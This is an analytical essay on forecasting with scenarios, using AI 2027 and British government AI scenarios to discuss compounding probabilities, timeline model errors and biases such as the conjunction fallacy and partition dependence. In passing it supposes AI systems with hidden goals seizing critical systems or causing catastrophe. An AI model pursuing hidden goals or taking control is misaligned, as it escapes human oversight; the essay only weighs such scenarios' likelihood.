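One weakness of AI 2027's slowdown ending is that it depends on luck, as Shell's three-miracles scenario did. The MIRI commentator finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in it and calls it an exercise in hope. Lifland agrees that the people in it are luckier than they should expect to be.

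### Why the most likely path is still unlikely

A path with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If each step is 90 per cent likely, the probability is about 35 per cent. For the whole path to have an even chance, each step would need to be about 93 per cent likely. AI 2027 has far more than ten steps, and few people would claim 93 per cent confidence in any of them.

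Even so, an improbable path can be more probable than any other. Suppose each of the ten steps has one alternative, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening regardless of what happened earlier. Of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible paths, the one in which the likelier outcome happens every time has a probability of 10.7 per cent. A path that departs from it only at one particular step has a probability of 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or 2.7 per cent. The main path is therefore four times as likely as the next most likely paths, but there is still an 89 per cent chance that events depart from it at least once. The most likely number of departures is two, which has a probability of about 30 per cent.

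An author can honestly describe a path as the best single guess while expecting it to be wrong in several places. The MIRI commentator calls AI 2027 "unrealistically smooth" and compares it to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take by imagining each stage going well. A kitchen renovation, for example, often runs late even though no particular setback was likely.

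### The most likely year and the median year

Unexpected events can also make the most likely year differ from the median, the year by which an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Wars, regulation and shortages can delay a technology by a decade or more, but good luck can bring it forward only as far as the present. The range of possible dates therefore extends further after the most likely year than before it, as in this invented example.

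| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving in that year | 5% | 16% | 13% | 10% | 8% | 48%, with no single year above 7% |
| Chance of having arrived by its end | 5% | 21% | 34% | 44% | 52% | – |

The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the median is 2030. There is a 79 per cent chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2027.

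In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note to AI 2027 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI at publication, but that their medians had been somewhat later. Alexander had suggested at the time of publication that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five futures would be slower. Because the title names 2027, readers could easily miss that the scenario was faster than the median forecasts.

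In early 2026 the group pointed out in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with newer medians or with the output of a new model. Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035 over the same period. Both now expected AGI noticeably later, but neither had ever been confident that it would arrive in 2027.

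### The model behind the date

One version of the timelines model that accompanied AI 2027 extrapolated the "time horizon" of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that the horizon doubled at regular intervals. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that this pattern would continue, 45 per cent that each doubling would come faster than the last, and 10 per cent that the doublings would slow down.

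The accelerating version caused the most trouble. Its first doubling took about 4.5 months, and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before. The times form a geometric series:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

An infinite number of doublings therefore fits into 45 months, after which the time horizon is infinite, whatever its starting value. A system that began with a horizon of a few billionths of a second would reach infinity on the same day as one that began at 15 minutes.

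A physicist who went through the published code in 2025 pointed this out, along with several other problems. The forecasters had fixed the 10 per cent figure without allowing for uncertainty, though the result depended heavily on it. Even their "exponential" curve grew faster than exponentially, because they separately assumed that AI would speed up research. There were only 11 measurements, and a different accelerating curve matched them about as well. It gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030, while the original accelerating curve gave an infinite one.

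Lifland defends acceleration on conceptual grounds. He expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and a steady exponential never becomes infinite. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. If he is right, growth must become faster than exponential at some point, but this does little to show that it will do so by 2027. He concedes that the curve's shape is very hard to determine and that people disagree wildly about how long a horizon would be enough to automate coding.

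The group accepted some of the corrections and paid the critic a small bounty, but maintained that 2027 was a serious possibility. In December 2025 it replaced the model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new version puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumes that AI speeds up research less before that point. Lifland still expects some form of acceleration, and now puts its probability at 90 per cent.

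How much this damages the story depends on how the team used the model. Lifland says that they did the timelines work fairly late, mainly to explain their reasoning, and that it changed little in the story. The date therefore rested more on the team's judgement than readers would infer from the charts. The order of events could still be right on a slower schedule. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group judged that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the story.

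### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

A sceptic can argue that AI 2027 is unlikely as a whole because it depends on so many events. The race ending requires, among other things, that coding is automated early, China steals the weights, AI systems improve themselves within a year and develop goals of their own, and the committee votes to continue. If there are eight such requirements and each has a 60 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all eight is less than 2 per cent.

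The authors reply that many details are only illustrations and that other paths lead to similar ends. Lifland calls the catastrophe "overdetermined" once everyone defers to AI systems with the wrong goals, and says the biological weapon was just one mechanism they chose to write down. This is a good answer for some of the steps. Without a theft, a close American rival could put the same pressure on the committee, and many goals besides the one in the story would conflict with human survival. But every version still requires that AI become far more capable than people, that its developers fail to give it the right goals, and that nobody can stop it in time. A reader who doubts any of these disagrees with the authors about more than illustrative details.

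Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can also make an outcome look too unlikely, an error that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry, gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each stage, or about 2 per cent for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75 per cent.

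The 2015 estimate that Trump had a 2 per cent chance went wrong most clearly in the later stages. A candidate who has won the early contests has shown that he can win, so his chances in the remaining ones should rise. Trump's success does not prove that 2 per cent was too low, since unlikely things happen.

The same thing happens with AI. Lifland argues that early automation of coding would be a sign that progress needed less computing power than people feared, which would also make a fast climb to superintelligence more likely. Suppose early automation has a 20 per cent chance, and a fast climb has a 30 per cent chance overall but 60 per cent if automation comes early. The chance of both is 12 per cent. Multiplying the two overall chances would give only 6 per cent.

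In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's other complaints about the method. Yudkowsky says people forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. He says they also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push the answer as close to zero as they like by adding stages. He concludes that nobody should use the method.

Kaufman disagrees with Yudkowsky, who had used his estimate of the chance of reviving frozen bodies as one of his bad examples. Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and he points out that businesses successfully use separate estimates of how many people will complete each step towards a purchase. He admits that it is hard to imagine a surprising run of successes vividly enough to update on it. His first attempt also contained so many "other" categories that they alone implied a 75 per cent chance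 of failure. His case for the method is still better than Yudkowsky's case for abandoning it, because a guess at the whole outcome rests on the same assumptions but leaves them unstated, so nobody can correct them.

Arguing that many paths lead to an outcome can exaggerate its probability, as TFD observes in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, if each path is given too high a probability. Five independent paths at 20 per cent each give a 67 per cent chance that at least one comes true. If the right figure for each is 5 per cent, the total is only 23 per cent. The paths to an AI catastrophe are also not independent, since most of them need AI to become far more capable than people and would fail together if it did not.

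## What experiments show about working through scenarios

People tend to think an outcome more probable after imagining it, and psychologists have shown this in experiments since the 1970s. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) tested the effect before the 1976 American presidential election by asking 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did. According to *The Availability Heuristic* (Kitzmann and Mistele), the students knew that the victory was hypothetical.

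Carroll also asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the season, but they did not predict a better record. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the imagined result, and their answers were no different from those of students who only imagined it.

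In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) describe several similar studies. In one from 1977, people read case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Although they knew the event was invented, they came to think it was more likely. In another study, people who explained why they might succeed at a set of anagrams became more confident that they would. Such changes can last. People who had explained a social theory were still more confident in it a week later.

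There are two main accounts of why this happens. One is that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples and reasons come to mind, and imagining something makes the reasons for it easier to recall. The other comes from the psychologist Derek Koehler's review of these studies, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argues that when people explain or imagine something, they temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. While they do this, they interpret evidence in its favour and search less for support for alternatives.

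If Koehler is right, scenario writers are especially prone to this effect, because they have to treat assumptions as settled while they write, as the AI 2027 team did. An accountancy partner who spends a week assuming that AI agents will take over the drafting may then see a successful trial as the start of that change and a failed one as a temporary setback. The partner may never look for firms that tried the software and gave it up.

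The direction of the effect is well established, but its size outside the laboratory is less clear. Working through a scenario may sway an analyst who has followed a subject for years less than it sways a student with a passing interest in an election, because the analyst has more firm beliefs about the subject.

### Adding detail and naming parts

Even experienced forecasters can make a related error, which is to give two events together a higher probability than one of them alone. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported on a test of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average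 estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

This breaks the conjunction rule, since every future with both an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. The invasion made the story more convincing because it gave a reason for the suspension. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. People who read a single published scenario also see only one version, the detailed one, and may never ask how likely its ending would have seemed without the story.

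In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, a review of scenario planning, Wright and Goodwin note that the effect also applies to the sequences of events in scenarios. When each event causes the next, people judge the whole chain to be more probable than their estimates for the separate events would justify. Building scenarios may therefore make planners too confident that they can anticipate the future.

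Tversky and Koehler proposed a more general explanation in 1994, called support theory. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If *s*(A) is the support for A and *s*(B) is the support for its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

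*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

When people judge the named parts of an event separately, the probabilities they give usually add up to more than the probability given to the event as a whole. Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid. In one study, people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58 per cent on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73 per cent.

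Suppose the accountancy partners are considering whether the firm will stop hiring trainees by 2030. If "it stops" has a support of 2 and "it continues" has 6, they judge the chance of stopping to be 2/8, or 25 per cent. Then somebody lists three ways it could happen: the firm runs short of money, a software company buys it, or universities take over the training. If these have supports of 1.5, 1 and 1.5, the total for stopping rises to 4 and the judged chance to 4/10, or 40 per cent, although the partners have no new evidence. If they also list ways hiring could continue, and this raises its support from 6 to 9, the judged chance of stopping falls to 4/13, or 31 per cent.

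Support theory also explains how a set of probabilities can add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen, and each has a support of 2. Someone judging them one at a time compares each with "anything else". The other two outcomes would have a total support of 4 if considered separately, but lumped together they may get only 3. Each outcome then gets a probability of 2/(2 + 3), or 40 per cent, for a total of 120 per cent.

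Naming the parts can make an estimate more accurate as well as higher. More than nine in ten deaths in the United States are due to natural causes, so the estimate of 73 per cent was closer to the truth than 58 per cent. The list may have reminded people of deaths they had forgotten to count.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on experts. His book *Expert Political Judgment* describes a project of almost 20 years in which he compared political experts' forecasts with events. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts typically had a doctorate and an average of 12 years' work in their field. Tetlock placed them on a scale between "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. In the main study, the foxes' forecasts were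 more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

In chapter 7, Tetlock describes exercises in which some of the experts worked through scenarios. According to Econlib (2006), one exercise dealt with the possible break-up of Canada and another with the Japanese economy. The experts first answered a simple question about whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to about 100 per cent. They then gave a probability to each branch in a set of more specific futures, which combined election results for the separatists, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. These probabilities added up to 158 per cent on average.

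The foxes' probabilities added up to 209 per cent. According to Econlib, foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. They can supply plausible details for almost any scenario and are willing to take it seriously. The hedgehogs dismissed many of the stranger scenarios, so they inflated their probabilities less, but the exercise also did little to reduce the overconfidence it was meant to correct.

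The experts then scaled their numbers down to add up to 100 per cent, but Collins reports that the foxes did not return to their original answers and that their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. An invented example shows why scaling doesn't restore the original estimates. An expert starts with a 20 per cent chance that Canada will break up and an 80 per cent chance that it won't. She then divides the break-up into five branches at 14 per cent each and the country's survival into two at 44 per cent each, for a total of 70 + 88 = 158 per cent. After scaling, the chance of a break-up is 70/158, or 44 per cent, which is more than double her first estimate because she divided the break-up into more branches than survival.

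The evidence of incoherence is stronger than the evidence of lost accuracy. Only one of the futures can happen, so probabilities that total 158 per cent are wrong regardless of what happens to Canada. The accuracy result, however, depends on how a few large events turned out. Canada survived, but in 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only 50.6 to 49.4 per cent. If one voter in a hundred had switched sides, the foxes who had raised their estimates might have seemed more accurate.

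### Considering more than one outcome

The usual remedy for the bias that comes from imagining one outcome is to imagine another. Researchers before Hirt and Markman had found that people became less biased towards an outcome after explaining its opposite. But it was unclear why this worked, or whether the second outcome had to be the opposite of the first.

Hirt and Markman compared three possible reasons, using the example of a child who moves from special education into an ordinary classroom and whose school work may improve, stay the same or get worse. Some people first explain why the work might improve, others why it might get worse, and both groups then explain why it might stay the same.

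| What people might be doing | Predicted judgements of the two groups | Predicted confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the two outcomes they explained | The group that explained an improvement is more optimistic | High |
| Choosing the middle of the scale because they are unsure | Both groups answer at the midpoint | Low |
| Imagining further outcomes and judging which comes most easily | Both groups give the same answer, which need not be the midpoint | High |

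In three experiments, participants explained either one hypothetical outcome or two, then judged what was likely to happen. In the first two, explaining two outcomes reduced the bias toward an explained outcome, even when neither was the opposite of the other. The researchers attributed this to participants thinking of further alternatives on their own. In the third experiment, the plausibility of the second outcome mattered, so an alternative that nobody believes is unlikely to help.

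This seems to conflict with Tetlock's results, since his experts also considered many outcomes. Part of the difference may come from how people gave their answers. In studies like Hirt and Markman's, people typically mark one point on a scale between two outcomes, so moving towards one means moving away from the other. Tetlock's experts gave each branch a separate number, so they could raise all the numbers at once. If so, considering alternatives helps most when people have to weigh them against one another. In addition, the bias that Hirt and Markman reduced was caused by the explanation task itself, and reducing it is a more modest achievement than making an expert's ordinary forecasts more accurate.

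Wright and Goodwin suggest that several scenarios with different chains of causes could reduce overconfidence in any single one. But they add that if all the scenarios come from the same people's assumptions, writing them may strengthen those assumptions. They cite an observation that participants in scenario exercises regularly choose economic factors such as exchange rates and interest rates. Four scenarios built on those factors would offer fewer than four distinct alternatives.

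### Asking for surprises

Most of these experiments tested a mental process that scenario planners rely on. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested a step in the planning method itself. In that method, participants diagram the related causes of a result, such as the number of deaths from an epidemic, and then choose the two most extreme results that are still plausible. Planners ask for plausible results rather than probable ones because they hope this will help people think beyond what has happened before.

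The researchers ran the experiment during the coronavirus pandemic. Some participants considered further waves of the virus in the UK, and others considered the British housing market. Each participant gave low and high values for the results of several diagrams, some simple and some complex. Depending on the group, the researchers asked for extreme values that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising".

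People who received the word "plausible" gave values that did not differ significantly from those of people who received "probable". A follow-up analysis showed that participants understood the two words similarly. The word "surprising" produced more extreme values than either, and the complexity of the diagram made no difference.

This is a problem for planners who tell participants that a scenario only has to be plausible, because many participants may think they are being asked for something fairly likely. Changing one word is also an easy improvement. But a wider range is useful only if the future is likely to fall outside the narrower one, and the experiment cannot show that because it did not compare people's estimates with events. People who read the word "surprising" may simply have followed the instruction. The experiment also tested only one step of the method, which people did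 individually, and left out the discussion and story-writing that follow.

### A randomised trial of training

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence agencies. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments run within it. Over two years, volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83 per cent were men and their average age was 36.

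In the first year, which began in September 2011, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups. A third of the groups received no training, a third received scenario training and a third received probability training. Each course took about 45 minutes. In some groups people forecast alone, in others they worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and in the rest they worked in teams of up to 25. Another 653 people traded in prediction markets, which Mellers and colleagues analysed elsewhere.

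The scenario course taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change, write incoherent scenarios or assign probabilities totalling more than 100 per cent to mutually exclusive outcomes. The probability course taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, extrapolate trends and watch for common biases.

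The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. For a question with two possible outcomes, someone who gives 90 per cent to the outcome that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If the other outcome happens, the score is 1.62. Always answering 50 per cent gives 0.5.

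On average, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training (*p* < 0.001), and people with probability training were more accurate than either group (*p* = 0.026 compared with scenario training). Average scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month show when the training helped.

| How people worked | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
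|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Scenario training helped most in the first week, when forecasters had the least news to draw on. By the middle weeks its advantage over no training had almost disappeared, and in the last week scenario-trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams. Probability training kept its advantage throughout.

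Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analysed the same tournament and found no difference between the two courses. Compared with no training, scenario training improved scores by 11 per cent and probability training by 10 per cent. Their first-year analysis included only the 384 forecasters who had attempted more than 30 questions. This leaves out people who made little effort, but it also weakens the comparison. Mellers and colleagues had found that trained forecasters attempted fewer questions than untrained ones, so the cut-off may have removed different kinds of people from each group. Both courses were better than none in both analyses, but it is less certain whether probability training was better than scenario training.

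Neither analysis can show that telling stories about the future improves forecasts. According to Chang and colleagues, the scenario course taught forecasters to make their probabilities coherent, challenge assumptions, identify the main causes, consider best and worst cases, and avoid over-correction. The improvement could have come from any of these. Forecasters taught that their probabilities must add up to 100 per cent had been warned against the mistake that Tetlock's experts made. To isolate the effect of storytelling, researchers would have to teach all the forecasters about probabilities and ask only half of them to write scenarios.

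Later years of the tournament do not settle the question, because the organisers merged the two courses in the second year. In the fourth year, they asked trained forecasters to tick which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes (sets of similar past events) were more accurate, while those that used "wildcards, accidents, and black swans" showed no significant difference. But the forecasters chose which principles to use, and comparison classes may be easiest to find for questions that are easy to forecast anyway.

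Training also did little to help forecasters anticipate a surprise. One question in 2011 asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, roughly the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without a death. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the answer became yes. The trained teams' average score was 1.44, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

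### How far this applies to AI

Questions in the tournament stayed open for an average of 102 days, so forecasters soon learned whether they had been right. It also helped that they could look up how often similar events had happened. Scenarios about AI often cover five years or more, which delays feedback, and the changes they describe may have no close precedent. Wright and Goodwin point to weather forecasters, whose probabilities are often excellent, as people who benefit from quick and clear feedback. Forecasts about superintelligence in 2040 can't provide feedback that quickly.

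Evidence on long-range forecasts is scarce because researchers have to wait so long for results. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. The researchers also considered how different histories would have changed the results. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022 and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war, so even after decades, how a group of forecasters is judged can depend on one event.

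The logical errors are the findings most likely to carry over to AI. Probabilities that add up to 158 per cent are as wrong for futures of AI as for futures of Canada, and professional forecasters broke the conjunction rule on a question about international crises, which many AI scenarios include. AI experts may be especially prone to these errors when they work through many scenarios, because they can think of a convincing mechanism for nearly every one.

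It is harder to know whether working through scenarios would make their forecasts more accurate, because this depends on their initial estimates. Wright and Goodwin argue that planners often give rare, unprecedented events a probability close to zero, sometimes because they have never thought of them. Someone who moves from 1 to 5 per cent after reading a scenario about an AI system taking over a power grid may be correcting an oversight or responding to a vivid story. Based on the laboratory studies, we would expect a rise in either case.

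Readers can write down an estimate before working through a scenario, then give a rival scenario the same attention. This partly separates what they learned from the effect of having only one story in mind. Suppose an accountancy partner puts the chance that AI agents will do most of the drafting by the end of 2027 at 30 per cent, and raises it to 45 per cent after writing a story in which they do. The partner then writes an equally careful story in which insurers refuse to cover returns drafted by AI, and lowers the estimate to 33 per cent. Most of the original rise probably came from considering only one story. The remaining three points may reflect something the partner learned, but only if the partner can say what it was.

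## Why the scenarios in a set are not equally likely

Most scenario sets come without probabilities. Each scenario gets a name, a summary and about the same number of pages, so readers easily slip into treating them as equally likely. Suppose hiring three trainees a year would keep the accountancy firm solvent in three of its four scenarios. A partner who concludes that the plan has a 75 per cent chance of working, or who takes a simple average of the firm's profits across the four, has given each scenario a probability of 25 per cent.

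Equal weights on a two-by-two grid imply that both outcomes of each uncertainty are equally likely and that the uncertainties are independent, so learning about one would not change the odds of the other. The partners believe neither. Their earlier estimates for an early takeover by agents and for the signature rule give this grid.

| | The rule stands in 2032 | The rule has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take over by the end of 2027 | 15% | 15% |
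| Agents do not take over by then | 63% | 7% |

Giving each of the four combinations a 25 per cent chance would more than triple the probability of the least likely one and more than halve that of the most likely one.

### The principle of indifference

The usual argument for equal weights is the principle of indifference, or principle of insufficient reason. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* describes it as assigning a probability of 1/*K* to each of *K* mutually exclusive events when nothing is known about how likely they are. The events must also cover every possibility, because otherwise their probabilities should sum to less than 1.

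The principle works well for a die because the six faces are an obvious list of outcomes and the symmetry of the cube is a physical reason to treat them alike. There is no obvious list of possible futures, so the probability the principle gives depends on how the partners divide them. If they ask only whether agents will take over by the end of 2027, there are two answers and "yes" gets 50 per cent. If they use the three periods from their original estimate (by the end of 2027, 2028 to 2030, and later or never), a takeover by the end of 2027 gets 33 per cent. If they split the middle period into single years, there are five possibilities and it gets 20 per cent.

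Always using the finest possible division wouldn't help, because there is always a finer one. Years divide into months, and any story about the future can be split by adding another detail. The same difficulty affects quantities that vary continuously. Suppose somebody knows only that the time horizon of AI systems will double every two to twelve months. If all doubling times in that range are equally likely, the chance of one below four months is 2/10, or 20 per cent. But the same range is also one to six doublings a year, and a doubling time below four months means more than three doublings a year. If all rates in that range are equally likely, the chance of the same outcome is 3/5, or 60 per cent.

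### Dividing the British scenarios in different ways

The British government's five AI scenarios for 2030 follow three trajectories. Two scenarios belong to the trajectory in which AI progress has slowed, two to the one in which it has continued, and only Take-Off to the third. A reader who wants to treat the possibilities equally could, for example, give each scenario the same probability, which puts Take-Off at 20%, or give each trajectory the same probability, which puts it at about 33%.

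| What gets equal weight | Progress has slowed | Progress has continued | Progress has taken off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five scenarios | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Each of the three trajectories | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Each of six scenarios, after splitting Take-Off in two | 33% | 33% | 33% |

For the last row, the reader might split Take-Off into two versions, one in which AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems and another in which engineers catch them in time. If every scenario is treated as equally likely, the chance of the fastest trajectory then rises from 20 to 33 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. A third version would raise it to 43 per cent (3/7).

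The team chose the number of scenarios in each trajectory based on what it thought was worth showing. This was a reasonable way to give policy teams a varied set, but the counts are not evidence that take-off is half as likely as continued progress.

The Government Office for Science says that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside the scope of its report and that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive. It expects the real future to include elements from each, or to move from one to another. For example, AI progress might resemble Slow Burn until 2028 and then take off. Readers therefore misuse the set if they give the scenarios 20 per cent each, or any other percentages that add up to 100.

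One of the report's key findings is that global competition will probably continue, with spheres of influence led by the United States and China. If that is right, there is some reason to think Augmented Growth is less likely than Transformation Economy, because Augmented Growth relies on international standards to keep AI systems mostly secure, while Transformation Economy has little international cooperation. This reason is weak, since rival countries do sometimes agree on technical standards, but it is still a better basis for judging likelihood than the number of scenarios.

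### How categories affect people's estimates

The number of categories affects people's probability estimates, even though few people consciously apply the principle of indifference to the future. Psychologists call this partition dependence. Fox and Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) reports five studies in which people's probabilities were biased towards an equal split between whatever events the researchers had listed. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

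Sometimes people hardly adjust at all. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a review of ways to obtain probabilities from experts, gives the example of an expert who assigns men and women the same chance of developing blood clots.

The wording of a question can have this effect even without a list. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2003 that the first wording drew people's answers towards a half and the second towards one divided by the number of alternatives. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of these experiments with 603 Americans, each of whom saw only one kind of wording. The table gives the median answers.

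| Event | Wording that suggests two possibilities | Wording that suggests all the alternatives | Equal split between the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| Michigan wins a title contested by seven lacrosse teams | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| IBM's share price rises the most out of 30 companies | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The warmest day falls between Monday and Friday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
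| An applicant gets a job when 10 of 100 applicants will | 70% | 50% | 10% |

The second kind of wording raised people's answers to the question about weekdays, where an equal split is above a half because five of the seven days are weekdays. The wording therefore does not simply make people give lower numbers. Having some relevant information did not remove the effect. In the job question, participants had also read part of a letter describing the applicant as cheerful, bright and hard-working but somewhat set in her ways, and the wording still moved their median answer by 20 percentage points.

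Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003, and the difference for IBM was not statistically significant. Many participants also ignored the wording. A third of those who saw the yes-or-no question about Sunday still gave an answer close to one in seven. The original experiments had also found an effect on choices. When people could take $10 for certain or bet on one company's shares to win $50, 23 per cent bet under the first wording and 11 per cent under the second. In the repeat, the figures were 21 and 24 per cent. Participants in the repeat knew they would not receive the winnings, which may have affected the result, but the evidence that categories affect people's estimates is now much stronger than the evidence that they affect these choices.

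Market evidence suggests that having money at stake does not remove the bias. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013), Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues studied prediction markets, where people trade claims that pay out if an event happens. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* describes an experiment on how many play-off games the Miami Heat basketball team would win in 2006. One group traded separate claims on 4 to 7 wins and on 8 to 11 wins, and another traded a single claim on 4 to 11. Together, the two claims implied a higher probability than the single claim, though they covered the same results.

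The researchers found similar patterns in 153 markets run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs and in records of 6.3 million racehorse starts. They accept that other theories could explain any one of their four studies but argue that none explains all four.

Knowing more about the subject reduces the bias, according to Fox and Clemen. Knowing about probability doesn't seem to be enough, since they found the bias in their fifth study among top experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking other people for probabilities. Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't help either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that untrained people's lower and upper probabilities also depended on the categories.

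*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a mathematical account of how people judge probabilities, offers one explanation of why knowledge helps. It assumes that people estimate a probability from a limited number of cases that come to mind, starting as if they had already seen the same number of cases of each alternative. In a simple version with one such starting case per alternative, someone who thinks of *N* cases, *k* of which involve the event, and who has *M* alternatives in mind gives the event a probability of

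(*k* + 1) / (*N* + *M*).

Suppose somebody imagines ten futures for AI, one of which involves take-off. If they consider only two categories, "take-off" and "no take-off", their estimate of the probability of take-off is 2/12, or 17 per cent. If they consider five categories, it is 2/15, or 13 per cent. Someone with 100 futures, ten of them involving take-off, would estimate 10.8 per cent with two categories and 10.5 per cent with five. The number of categories matters less in the second case because there is more information to outweigh the starting assumption.

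This differs from support theory, in which naming the parts of an event makes it seem more likely by bringing more evidence to mind. Fox and Clemen argue that this and other earlier explanations cannot fully explain their results. Splitting Take-Off into two scenarios makes it seem more likely in both ways, by giving the reader more reasons to expect it and by giving it a larger share of the list.

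### Attention, plausibility and probability

Many scenario planners still have good reasons for treating scenarios as equally likely. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, summarises the case made by planners trained at Shell and SRI. Managers who consider all the scenarios equally likely will prepare a plan for each one, but if one is labelled "most likely", they may focus on it and ignore the rest. The least likely scenario may also bring the greatest threat or opportunity. Teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable they are, so arguing over percentages can use up time they need for planning.

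These are all arguments for giving scenarios equal attention, which is a decision about how a team spends its time. A hospital may spend one day rehearsing for a train crash and another rehearsing for a power cut without anyone thinking the two are equally likely. Similarly, the accountancy partners can give each of their four scenarios an afternoon while believing that one has a 63 per cent chance and another 7 per cent. Shell's planners gave time to their three-miracles scenario, which they thought very unlikely.

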